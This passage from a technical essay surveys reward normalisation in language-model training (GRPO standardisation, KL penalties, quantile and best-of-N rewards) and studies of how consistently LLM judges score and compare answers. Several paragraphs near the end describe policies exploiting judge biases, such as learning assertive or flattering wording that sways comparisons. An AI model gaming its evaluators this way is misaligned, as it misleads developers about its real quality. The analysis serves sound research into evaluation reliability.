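| C | 1, 8, 8.5, 9 | −5.63, 1.38, 1.88, 2.38 | −1.72, 0.42, 0.57, 0.73 | −1, −0.33, 0.33, 1 |

On prompt A the best answer scores 0.3 points higher than the worst, and on prompt B it scores 9 points higher. Centring preserves both gaps, so moving the same amount of probability from the worst answer to the best raises the expected reward 30 times as much on B as on A. Standardisation makes the gap 2.68 on both prompts, so if an update can improve only one of them, the standardised rewards no longer favour B.

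Whether this is a mistake depends on why A's scores are so close together. If the four answers are almost equally good, standardisation makes a trivial difference count as much as a serious one, and may mostly amplify the evaluator's noise. But if the evaluator uses a narrower part of the scale for A's topic, dividing by the standard deviation brings the prompts closer to a common scale. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

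For prompt C, standardisation and ranking give one answer advantages of opposite sign. Three of the prompt's four answers are good and one is terrible. The answer that scored 8 is above the group's average of 6.6, so its standardised advantage is positive, but it ranks third of four, so its rank advantage is negative.

The choice also changes the best policy. Suppose these four are the only possible answers to prompt C, the reference model gives each a probability of 25%, $\beta = 1$, and the advantages serve as fixed rewards. The exponential formula for the best policy then gives these probabilities:

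| Score of the answer | Standardised | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 7% |
| 8 | 27% | 14% |
| 8.5 | 32% | 27% |
| 9 | 37% | 52% |

Ranking raises the probability of the best answer, but it also more than doubles the probability of the terrible one, because it treats the step from 1 to 8 as no larger than the step from 8.5 to 9.

### A different penalty for each prompt

With a KL penalty, dividing the rewards by a fixed standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ has a simple interpretation:

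$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r}{\sigma(x)}\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} \;=\; \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\sigma(x)\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)$$

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best for that prompt. Standardisation therefore has the same effect as keeping the raw reward and using a penalty of strength $\beta\sigma(x)$. With $\beta = 0.04$, the strength is 0.0045 on prompt A and 0.134 on prompt B, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model is much weaker on prompt A, where there is less to gain.

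*Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) calculates how far the best policy moves from the starting policy when rewards are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$ is large, the KL divergence between the two policies is about $p(1-p)/(2\beta^2)$ with raw rewards, where $p$ is the starting policy's success rate on the prompt. With standardised rewards, according to the paper, it is about $1/(2\beta^2)$ on every prompt. The divergence on a prompt with a 5% success rate would be about a fifth of that on a prompt with a 50% rate under raw rewards, and about the same under standardised rewards.

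### Where GRPO stops

GRPO estimates a new standard deviation from each group sampled from the current policy, so $\sigma(x)$ changes during training. Vojnovic and Yun therefore look for policies that GRPO without clipping would leave unchanged. Their result depends on the group size and the form of the penalty.

In groups of two, where advantages are always +1 or −1, GRPO maximises the chance of beating another answer from the same policy, minus the chance of losing to it. Nash learning from human feedback uses the same signal. In very large groups, GRPO maximises the expected gain in reward divided by the standard deviation, $\sigma(x)$. The effective penalty is again $\beta\sigma(x)$, which shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer.

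GRPO's penalty differs from the usual one as well. For each sampled answer it computes

$$D(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1$$

Averaged over the policy's own answers, $D$ equals the KL divergence. But an update depends on how the penalty changes when the policy changes, and GRPO calculates this as though the sampling probabilities stayed the same. Vojnovic and Yun show that the resulting updates match a different penalty, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, in which the two models have swapped places. It isn't clear that DeepSeek intended this. A policy that GRPO leaves unchanged satisfies

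$$\pi(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{1 - A(y)/\beta}$$

for every answer it can produce, where $A(y)$ is the answer's expected advantage. In the usual solution, the reference probability is multiplied by an exponential. The two multipliers are nearly equal when the advantage is much smaller than $\beta$, but GRPO's grows without limit as the advantage approaches $\beta$.

With two possible answers and noise-free rewards, the policy has a closed form. Write $q$ for the reference model's probability of giving the better answer:

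$$\pi_{\text{two}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1-\beta+\sqrt{(1-\beta)^2+4\beta q}\right), \qquad \pi_{\text{large}} = \frac{1+2\beta^2 q+\sqrt{1+4\beta^2 q(1-q)}}{2(1+\beta^2)}$$

The first formula is for groups of two and the second is for very large groups. Neither depends on the size of the reward gap. Suppose $q$ is 1%, $\beta$ is 0.04, and the better answer leads by 0.01 points. The usual objective with raw rewards raises the better answer's probability to 1.3%. GRPO raises it to 96% with groups of two and to 99.8% with very large groups. Both GRPO results would be the same if the lead were 10 points.

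Noise in the evaluator restores some information about the gap, because the strength of a preference can then affect training through how often each answer wins, as in the Bradley–Terry model. If the evaluator favours the better answer in only 60% of pairs, the margin between that answer's wins and losses is 0.2, and Vojnovic and Yun's formula for groups of two uses $\beta/0.2$ in place of $\beta$. This lowers the better answer's final probability from 96% to about 80%.

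To restore the exponential solution, the developer must both stop dividing by the standard deviation and correct the penalty so that its updates match those of the ordinary KL divergence. Correcting only the penalty can leave more than one best policy when groups are large.

### Right-or-wrong rewards and the arcsine

When a program marks answers as right or wrong, we can write down exactly what standardisation optimises. Let $p$ be the policy's chance of answering a prompt correctly, let $R$ be 1 or 0, and let $\nabla$ denote the direction in which to change the network's parameters to increase a quantity fastest. The derivation by Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, treats the group as large enough to give the true mean and standard deviation:

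1. With raw rewards, the average update is $\mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log\pi(y)]$. Because $\nabla\log\pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$, this equals the sum of $\nabla\pi(y)$ over the right answers, which is $\nabla p$. Training climbs the success rate.
2. Centring doesn't change the average update. The probabilities of all answers sum to 1, so $\mathbb{E}[\nabla\log\pi(y)] = 0$ and a constant subtracted from $R$ drops out.
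3. The standard deviation of a reward that is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Dividing by it gives an average update of $\nabla p/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.
4. The function $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ has slope $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right)$$

GRPO therefore does gradient ascent on the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts instead of the average of $p$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025) independently reached the same result in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*.

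The two objectives can rank the same models differently. Suppose one update would raise the success rate on an easier prompt from 50% to 60%, and another would raise it on a harder prompt from 1% to 5%. The first update increases the average success rate more, because it gains 10 points on its prompt and the second gains only 4. On the arcsine scale, the first gains 0.20 and the second 0.25, so the second increases GRPO's objective more.

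Other ways of computing advantages lead to other objectives, and the slope of each objective is the rate at which it rises with $p$. The table combines cases from Davis and Recht and from Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

| Treatment of the rewards | Objective | Slope at $p$ = 5% | at 50% | at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre only | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Centre, divide by the standard deviation | $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 4.6 | 2 | 4.6 |
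| Centre, divide by the variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 21 | 4 | 21 |
| Average the updates from right answers only | about $\log p$ | 20 | 2 | 1.05 |
| Standardise, then multiply by the failure rate | $\arcsin\sqrt{p}+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.4 | 1 | 0.23 |

Standardisation gives extra weight to prompts the policy almost always fails or almost always gets right. The last two rows are better suited to a developer who wants to emphasise only hard prompts.

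Real groups are finite, which makes the reweighting milder. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) proves that with groups of $G$ answers the slope lies between $2(G-1)/G$ and $\sqrt{G-1}$. For groups of eight these limits are 1.75 and 2.65, so the most favoured prompt counts at most about 1.5 times as much as the least favoured. With groups of two, both limits are 1 and standardisation doesn't reweight prompts, because every pair that gives a training signal has one right and one wrong answer, and therefore a standard deviation of 0.5.

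Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update from a group equals the group's standard deviation multiplied by the contrast between its right and wrong answers. With centring alone, the update equals the variance multiplied by the same contrast. The standard deviation and the variance are both largest when half the answers are right, but the variance falls faster towards the extremes. The slopes therefore don't mean that GRPO makes its largest updates on the hardest and easiest prompts.

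One calculation estimates the size of this effect from Llama-3.1-8B's success rates on 215,608 maths problems. If the contrast is the same for all problems, those with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total update under centring and 24.7% under standardisation with very large groups. In a simplified simulation with groups of eight, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%.

### A new objective or a better step size?

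Davis and Recht doubt that the choice among these objectives matters much. Each objective rises with $p$, so a policy flexible enough to answer every prompt correctly maximises all of them. They compare the choice to picking between two standard loss functions for a classifier, where the better one depends on the task.

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge (2026) defends dividing by the standard deviation as a way to train faster. Ge interprets the division as adapting the step size to how sharply the objective curves on each prompt, and proves that it speeds up convergence under mild conditions. The gain depends on the standard deviations of the rewards, and there is a gain only if they differ between prompts.

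These arguments are compatible with the arcsine result, because multiplying a prompt's update by a number changes both its step size and its weight in the objective. If training can eventually solve every prompt, the weights affect only how quickly it does so. They change the final model if it lacks the capacity to solve every prompt, if training stops early, or if training uses a KL penalty. With a penalty, even a perfectly flexible policy stops where a further gain in $p$ would raise the objective by less than it raises the penalty, and that point depends on the slope of the objective.

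The order of operations matters for the same reason. Some developers subtract the KL penalty from each answer's reward before standardising, while others apply it separately afterwards. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that subtracting it first distorts the arcsine objective by an amount that depends on how the penalty varies within the group. For example, when all the answers are right, their rewards differ only because of the penalty, and standardising enlarges those differences to the size of a normal reward signal, however small they were.

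### Transformations that keep the order

A developer can also change the gaps between rewards while keeping the answers in the same order. This can't change the best answer to a prompt if training has no penalty. When there is a penalty, the gaps determine how much probability each answer receives, so changing them can change the best policy a great deal.

In 2024, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a transformation for reward models trained on comparisons:

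$$u(x,y) = \log\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $r^{\text{ref}}(x)$ is the reward of a reference answer that is good enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $u$ is the log probability that an evaluator prefers $y$ to the reference answer. The transformed reward rises almost linearly for poor answers and flattens for good ones.

Suppose one answer would beat the reference answer 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With raw rewards and $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the second answer over the first by about 10. After the transformation, it multiplies them by only 1.01. The smaller change seems more sensible, since a reward model is unlikely to distinguish two such answers reliably.

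The reference answer is essential because comparisons determine rewards only up to a shift $b(x)$. This shift doesn't matter when training uses the reward unchanged, but a curved transformation treats high and low rewards differently, so an arbitrary shift would change the result. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 answers per prompt and used the 85th percentile of their rewards as the reference point.

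The quantile reward, which Matrenok and colleagues used to make training on single scored answers practical, needs no such choice. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) proves that any strictly increasing transformation of the raw reward leaves the quantiles unchanged, so quantiles discard all information about how large the scores are and how far apart they are. On every prompt without ties, the quantiles of the reference model's answers are spread evenly. A prompt like A, where all answers are nearly equal, therefore has the same distribution of rewards as a prompt like B, and the best policy moves equally far from the reference model on both.

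An answer's quantile is its chance of beating a random answer from the reference model. Training therefore maximises the policy's average quantile, which is its win rate against that model. This is the right target only if the developer cares about how often the policy wins and not by how much.

### Imitating the best of N and optimising the best of k

The logarithm of the quantile has a use of its own. Best-of-$N$ sampling improves answers without any training: a developer draws $N$ answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest score. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, worked out the distribution of the returned answer. Let $q(y)$ be the quantile of $y$, and ignore ties. For $y$ to come out on top, one of the $N$ draws must be $y$ and the other $N-1$ must score lower, so

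$$\pi_{\text{best-of-}N}(y) = N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,q(y)^{N-1} = N\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{(N-1)\log q(y)}$$

This has the same form as the solution of the KL-penalised objective, with reward $\log q(y)$ and $\beta = 1/(N-1)$. A single answer from a policy trained on log quantiles with $\beta = 1/3$ should therefore be distributed like the best of four answers from the reference model. When answers can tie, the reward needs a correction of at most $\log N/(N-1)$.

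Sessa and colleagues note that the logarithm mainly discourages bad answers. Improving an answer from the 1st percentile to the 50th adds 3.9 to its log quantile, while improving it from the 50th to the 99th adds only 0.7. The plain quantile rises by 0.49 in both cases. With a weak penalty, the choice of reward makes little difference, because both policies concentrate on quantiles near 1, where the two rewards rise at almost the same rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy for the plain quantile beats the reference model 90% of the time, and the best policy for the log quantile beats it 92% of the time.

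A developer may instead want to train a policy so that the best of its $k$ attempts is as good as possible. This suits programming, where a user can run several solutions and keep one that works. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026) proved in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* that ordinary training on single answers has the same best policy, provided the developer transforms the reward.

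For right-or-wrong rewards, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$, which has slope $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. Multiplying the reward on each prompt by this slope, evaluated at the best policy's success rate $p^*$, gives the same best policy. So does leaving the reward alone and dividing $\beta$ by the slope. The developer can find $p^*$ before training by estimating the reference model's success rate $p_{\text{ref}}$ and solving

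$$k(1-p^*)^{k-1} = \beta\log\frac{p^*(1-p_{\text{ref}})}{p_{\text{ref}}(1-p^*)}$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the solutions are:

| Reference model's success rate | Best policy for one attempt | Best policy for the best of four |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% |

Optimising the best of four attempts shifts weight to the prompts that the model almost never solves. Easy prompts get almost no weight, because a model that solves a prompt 90% of the time will solve it at least once in four attempts 99.99% of the time. Group standardisation gives extra weight to both the hardest and the easiest prompts.

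For rewards that vary continuously, Matrenok, Menet and colleagues derive the transformed reward

$$S_x(r) = k\int_{-\infty}^{r} F(u)^{k-1}\,du$$

where $F(u)$ is the share of the best policy's answers that score no higher than $u$. With $k = 4$, a small gain in score counts eight times as much at the top of this distribution as at the median. An improvement matters only if the other three attempts score lower, which is certain at the top but has a chance of only one in eight at the median. The transformation keeps the answers in order, but it emphasises excellent answers, whereas the log quantile emphasises avoiding terrible ones.

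Balashankar and colleagues reach a similar conclusion when success means beating the reference model's best of four answers. In their calculations, a reward that rises steeply at high quantiles, such as $e^{10q}$, works well for this goal. If an attacker can instead try repeatedly and keep the most harmful answer, the worst of the four matters, and a reward that rises steeply at low quantiles, such as $-e^{-10q}$, works better.

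## How consistently people and language models score and compare

Normalisation can't restore differences that are missing from the evaluator's scores. An evaluator may give several answers the same score and still prefer one when asked to compare them. The crowdworkers in Shah and colleagues' experiments made somewhat fewer errors when comparing than when scoring, but most of their tasks had correct answers. The true quality of most chatbot answers is unknown, so researchers usually check whether an evaluator's judgments agree with each other or with other people's.

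### The same answers, scored and compared

Bansal, Dang and Grover collected scores and comparisons of the same answers for *Peering Through Preferences* (2023). Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot, wrote five answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored single answers from 1 to 7. Separately, they chose the better of two answers or rated the two equal. The researchers showed GPT-3.5 each pair in both orders and recorded a tie if its choice changed. They then converted the scores into comparisons, so that a 5 beats a 4 and two 5s tie, and checked these against the direct comparisons.

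The two verdicts differed on 59.4% of pairs for humans and 58% for GPT-3.5. (The paper's introduction swaps these figures, but its table of results supports this order.) Most of the disagreements involve a tie:

| | Humans, 500 pairs | GPT-3.5, 42,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict from scores and comparisons | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format, a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

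Ties account for about 76% of the human disagreements and 85% of GPT-3.5's. But even when both formats produced a winner, the winners matched only 66% of the time for humans and 62% for GPT-3.5, compared with 50% by chance.

The difference in format may not explain most of this disagreement. Bansal and colleagues compared one person's comparisons with the majority verdict of three others, giving half a point when only one side called a tie, and found 62.7% agreement. Applying the same rule to the human column above gives 40.6 + 45.0/2 = 63.1%. Switching from comparisons to scores therefore changed the verdicts about as much as switching to a different annotator did.

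The choice between scores and comparisons also affected which system looked better. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's scores and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers to each of 553 new instructions. Evaluators then judged the chosen answers against those of an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003. The table shows how much each reward model raised Alpaca's win rate, according to human evaluators.

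| How people evaluated the answers | Gain, reward model trained on scores | Gain, reward model trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| Scoring | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that each format favours the system selected with that format. The evidence that scoring favours the system selected with scores is weak, since a difference of 0.7 points is about four instructions out of 553. It is clearer that a lead of almost six points under one format disappeared under the other.

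### Clustered scores and ties

Newer judges still produce many ties, even on long scales. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score answers to 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100. The model used only about 20 different values, and 66.5% of pairs of answers to the same prompt tied, compared with 16.1% under the reference scores supplied with the data.

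GPT-5 could often tell the tied answers apart when asked to compare them. In a separate test, Landesberg gave it 3,662 pairs that had tied on its own scores but not on the reference scores. It picked a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. The judge could therefore supply much of the information missing from its scores.

Many language-model judges cluster their scores near the top of the scale. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini gave full marks in 78.9% of 2,284 evaluations on a 0–5 scale. The clustering varies between models. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), where judges scored solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10, Alibaba's Qwen models put most solutions near 10, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS models used much of the range. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), the judges' average scores covered a narrower range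 than workers' ratings, and one Llama judge gave nearly constant scores.

Scores also vary from run to run. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that when judges scored each answer ten times, at least one score in five differed from the most frequent one. This noise does more harm under GRPO when scores cluster together. Suppose a judge would normally give four answers an 8 but by chance gives one of them a 9. Group standardisation turns 8, 8, 8, 9 into advantages of −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and 1.73, so the chance difference of one point produces as large a training signal as a real difference would.

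### How the scale changes the scores

Judges change how they score when the scale changes, so a developer who moves from a 0–5 scale to a 0–100 scale can't fully compensate by changing $\beta$, as they could if every score were simply multiplied by 20. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 different ranges and converted the results to a common 0–100 scale. On a deliberately awkward range, 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave 7.0 most often, which converts to 80. On the 0–5 scale it gave 5 most often, which converts to 100. The judge seems to favour round numbers near the top of the range, wherever the range ends.

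The effect is smaller on ordinary scales. Moving from 0–5 to 0–10 changed the converted score by more than 10 points for 4.8% of answers to a set of maths problems and 20% of answers in an instruction-following test. Some of these changes presumably come from ordinary variation between runs.

Telling the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer made maths scores much more consistent across ranges. On the 6.2–7.2 range, the share of large changes from the 0–5 scores fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult open-ended requests, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. Stronger judges were generally more consistent. When Kim and colleagues changed the range from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's scores moved by more than 10 points, compared with 99.1% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

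*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines which scale brings model judges' scores closest to people's. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored the same 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. Everyone could use fractions, so the scales differed in range but not in how finely they could be divided. The table gives the intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score. It is 1 when the two always match and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls if one side scores consistently higher.

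| Benchmark | Material judged | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| MoralChoice | Moral decisions | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| ToxiGen | Toxicity of statements | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| SummEval | Quality of summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness of answers | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of chatbot answers | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
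| All 150 items | | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |

Li and colleagues recommend 0–5, which gave the highest agreement overall and on four of the six benchmarks. However, the differences between scales are small for samples of 25 items, where a correlation near 0.5 has a standard error of roughly 0.15. The weak result for 0–10 may also come partly from the human raters, since the six men agreed with each other less on that scale than on 0–5 (0.836 against 0.904), although the six women agreed equally well on both.

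The gap between tasks was much larger. Agreement was high for similarity, toxicity and moral decisions, and low for the open-ended answers that developers most want a judge to score. This difference isn't visible in the overall figure of 0.853, which mostly reflects the large differences between items from different benchmarks. Individual judges were also less consistent on open-ended answers. A judge's own scores on the three scales had an average intraclass correlation of 0.949 on ToxiGen but only 0.740 on MT-Bench.

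The models also agreed with each other less than the people did on these tasks. On MT-Bench with the 0–5 scale, the reliability of the panel's average was 0.899 for people and 0.632 for models. Part of this gap arises because there were twelve people and only six models, and averaging more raters removes more noise. After correcting for panel size, reliability is still higher for one person (about 0.43) than for one model (about 0.22).

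### Scores that contradict the same judge's comparisons

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used newer judges to repeat the test of scores against comparisons, on 580 questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. They counted a contradiction whenever a judge's comparison of two answers didn't match its scores for them on a scale from 1 to 5, including when only one of the two methods gave a tie. The rate was 23.3% for Llama-3.1-70B, 28.0% for GPT-4o and 36.7% for the small Llama-3.2-3B. These rates are well below GPT-3.5's 58%, but the judges had an easier task because the researchers had balanced the data so that answers of every quality level were equally common.

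Their remedy uses information that a judge normally discards. Before a language model writes a score, it assigns a probability to every number it could write. Instead of taking the number it writes, one can calculate the expected score:

$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s} s\, p(s)$$

Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 3. The most likely score is 4 for both, but the expected scores are 4.4 and 3.6. Wang, Song and colleagues use the expected score. They also have the judge use a 100-point scale and convert the result to five points. Together, the two changes reduced contradictions from 23.3% to 14.9% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28.0% to 22.6% for GPT-4o.

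Part of this improvement is automatic, because when two scores tie and the comparison has a winner, even breaking the tie at random would remove half of these contradictions. Accuracy is therefore the more informative test, and it improved only slightly. On the five-point scale, the expected score was closer than the ordinary score to a human-verified reference in 51.8% of cases for Llama-3.1-70B and 50.3% for GPT-4o. On the 100-point scale, the figures were 54.5% and 55.6%. The method also needs the judge's token probabilities, which some commercial providers do not make available.

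In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) train the judge to give matching verdicts when it scores answers and when it compares them. Matching verdicts can still both be wrong, so consistency is worth having only if accuracy does not fall.

### Position bias and cycles

Comparisons have faults that single scores can't have. A judge may favour the answer it reads first, or the one it reads last, so researchers usually have it compare each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of comparisons, and treat a changed verdict as a tie. A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward model can reproduce such a cycle, because it would have to give A a higher reward than A.

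Strict cycles seem to be rare. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) tested six judges on school texts that teachers had compared for readability and on student essays that people had graded, and found essentially no strict cycles. The common inconsistency was that a judge tied A with B and B with C but preferred A to C, which happened in 4% to 29% of triples. This can be reasonable, because a judge that can't detect one small difference in quality may well detect two added together.

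Ties also explain most of the violations that Wang, Song and colleagues found, which affected 11.7% of sets of four answers for GPT-4o and 32.4% for Llama-3.2-3B. Combining each judge's probabilities of a win, loss and tie with the answers in both orders cut these rates to 2.8% and 8.1%.

Position bias is also concentrated in close pairs. On the readability texts, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. When its choice changed with the order, it nearly always chose whichever text came first. On the essays, it nearly always chose whichever came second, so a developer can't correct for the bias by assuming it always favours the same position.

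Brocai and Becker argue that these inconsistencies matter less than the literature suggests. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), for instance, measures how many of a judge's verdicts would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, and even the best models fail on roughly a quarter of its difficult cases. But under the Bradley–Terry model, the verdict on a close pair is nearly random, so a changed verdict is expected and affects the final ranking little. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict in only 22% of readability pairs, yet the ranking from its comparisons correlated with the teachers' ranking almost as well as GPT-5.4-nano's did (0.68 against 0.69). Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy correlated strongly with consistency on distant pairs (0.90) but only weakly with consistency on close pairs (0.25).

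Their argument depends on each text being compared many times, so that random errors cancel. Preference datasets lack this repetition, and a reward model only partly makes up for it by generalising. A reward computed from a single comparison during training keeps all of that comparison's random error.

When a judge ranks several answers at once, the order of any two can also depend on which other answers are in the group. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had Llama-3-70B rank three answers, then replaced one and had it rank them again. The two unchanged answers switched order in 7% to 14% of cases, depending on whether the replaced answer came last or first.

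### Which format is easier to mislead?

Tripathi and colleagues' main experiment tests whether irrelevant features sway the two formats equally. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench and recorded which each judge preferred. They then had a language model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its errors. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

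| Change to the losing answer | Flips when scoring | Flips when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| More assertive | 9.0% | 35.5% |
| More elaborate | 9.3% | 35.2% |
| More flattering | 9.7% | 34.9% |

These are averages over four judges, two Llama and two Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models were no more resistant than the smaller ones. The scores were already expected scores on a 1–7 scale. The judges made each comparison in both orders, so position bias doesn't explain the difference.

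A more assertive or elaborate answer to an open-ended question may really be better, so a second test used 400 prompts with formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges had to assess only whether an answer followed the instructions. When two answers followed them equally well, the judges gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. In direct comparisons they could declare a tie, but did so in only 2% to 7% of cases.

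Scores could also resist flips because they are insensitive to every difference between answers, including real errors. A judge that gives every answer a 6, for example, would never flip but would be useless. To test this, Tripathi and colleagues paired answers that followed all the instructions with assertive answers that broke one, two or three of them. Comparing became much less accurate, especially when the assertive answer broke only one or two instructions. Scoring still put the correct answer first about as often as it did without the assertive rewriting, so on this task at least, scores reflected the errors and not the style.

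This seems to conflict with Landesberg's finding that comparisons recover real differences that scores miss. Both results make sense if placing two answers side by side draws the judge's attention to any difference between them, whether in quality or only in tone. When the answers differ little, the judge's choices can be inconsistent. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's average scores for two sets of answers differed by only 0.19 points out of 10, yet it still picked winners when comparing them, and often picked a different one when asked again. Comparisons are therefore most useful when the answers differ in ways that matter, and riskiest late in training, when a policy's answers to a prompt may differ mainly in style.

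### Agreement with people and usefulness for training

Most of these studies judge a scorer by how well it agrees with people or with a reference score, but a training method may use only a small part of that agreement. In Landesberg's data, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all answers. However, 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores came from differences between prompts, and among answers to the same prompt the correlation was only 0.27. Using GPT-5's scores to pick the best of four answers gave 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given.

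Only the lower correlation matters for GRPO. The higher one is also easy to inflate. Adding deliberately unhelpful answers to the test raised it from 0.47 to 0.82 without making the judge any better at telling good answers apart. Landesberg also recalibrated five judges' scores with a curve that never reversed the order of any two scores. This improved the overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed the quality of the selected answers.

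Comparing answers instead of scoring them improved selection in one test but not in another. On 7,000 pairs, including 500 easy ones, it raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. But when Landesberg fixed the computing budget and used all six pairwise comparisons to choose among four answers, comparing did worse than scoring, both for GPT-4.1-mini and in a smaller trial with GPT-5.

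Even a good test of how well a judge selects answers uses a fixed set of answers, while training changes the answers in response to the judge. Random errors partly cancel over many updates, but a consistent preference for assertive wording doesn't, because the policy can learn to write that way. Two judges that agree with people equally often can therefore have very different effects on a policy, depending on whether their errors follow a pattern it can exploit. Tripathi and colleagues imitated this exploitation by rewriting the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard to be more assertive. The models rose sharply when judges compared answers and much less when judges scored them.

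Wang, Song and colleagues tested their expected scores in a small training experiment, using DPO to train two models on pairs chosen either by ordinary five-point scores or by expected scores on a 100-point scale. On an automated benchmark that corrects for answer length, the expected scores raised the win rate from 19.1% to 20.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.8% to 18.5% for Qwen2.5-7B. With 805 test questions, differences of this size could be due to chance.

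## Calibrating evaluators who disagree

Evaluators can give the same answer different scores because they use the scale differently, because one of them made a random error, or because they want different things from an answer. These causes need different remedies, and correcting for one can hide another.

| Cause | How it shows | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Different use of the scale | Two evaluators put the same answers in the same order but give them different scores | Convert the scores to a common scale |
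| Random error | One evaluator gives the same answer different scores on different occasions | Average several scores |
| Different values | Two evaluators keep preferring different answers, however often they judge them | Decide how to combine what people want |

Averaging ten scores from a harsh rater gives a precise score that is still too low. If two raters have different values, rescaling can give their scores the same average and spread, but the raters will still disagree about which answer is better.

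Annotators can use the same scale very differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators rated aesthetic quality from 1 to 5, and their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65. One annotator gave a 1 or a 5 10% of the time, and another 81% of the time. Comparisons didn't remove such habits entirely, since some annotators never declared a tie and one declared a tie in 25.7% of cases.

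A strict judge does no harm in GRPO if it scores every answer in a group, because centring removes its strictness from all the scores. Differences in strictness cause problems when different evaluators score different answers to the same prompt, when a reward model learns from pooled scores, or when a developer replaces one judge with another and wants to compare the results.

### A strict rater and a lenient one

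Suppose a strict rater and a lenient rater score separate sets of three answers to the same prompt. The strict rater gives scores of 2, 3 and 4, and the lenient rater gives 7, 8 and 9. If the developer pools the raw scores, the lenient rater's worst answer outscores the strict rater's best, so training favours whichever answers the lenient rater saw.

The usual correction is per-rater standardisation:

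1. Calculate the average $m_j$ and standard deviation $d_j$ of all the scores from rater $j$.
2. Replace each score $s$ from that rater with $(s - m_j)/d_j$.

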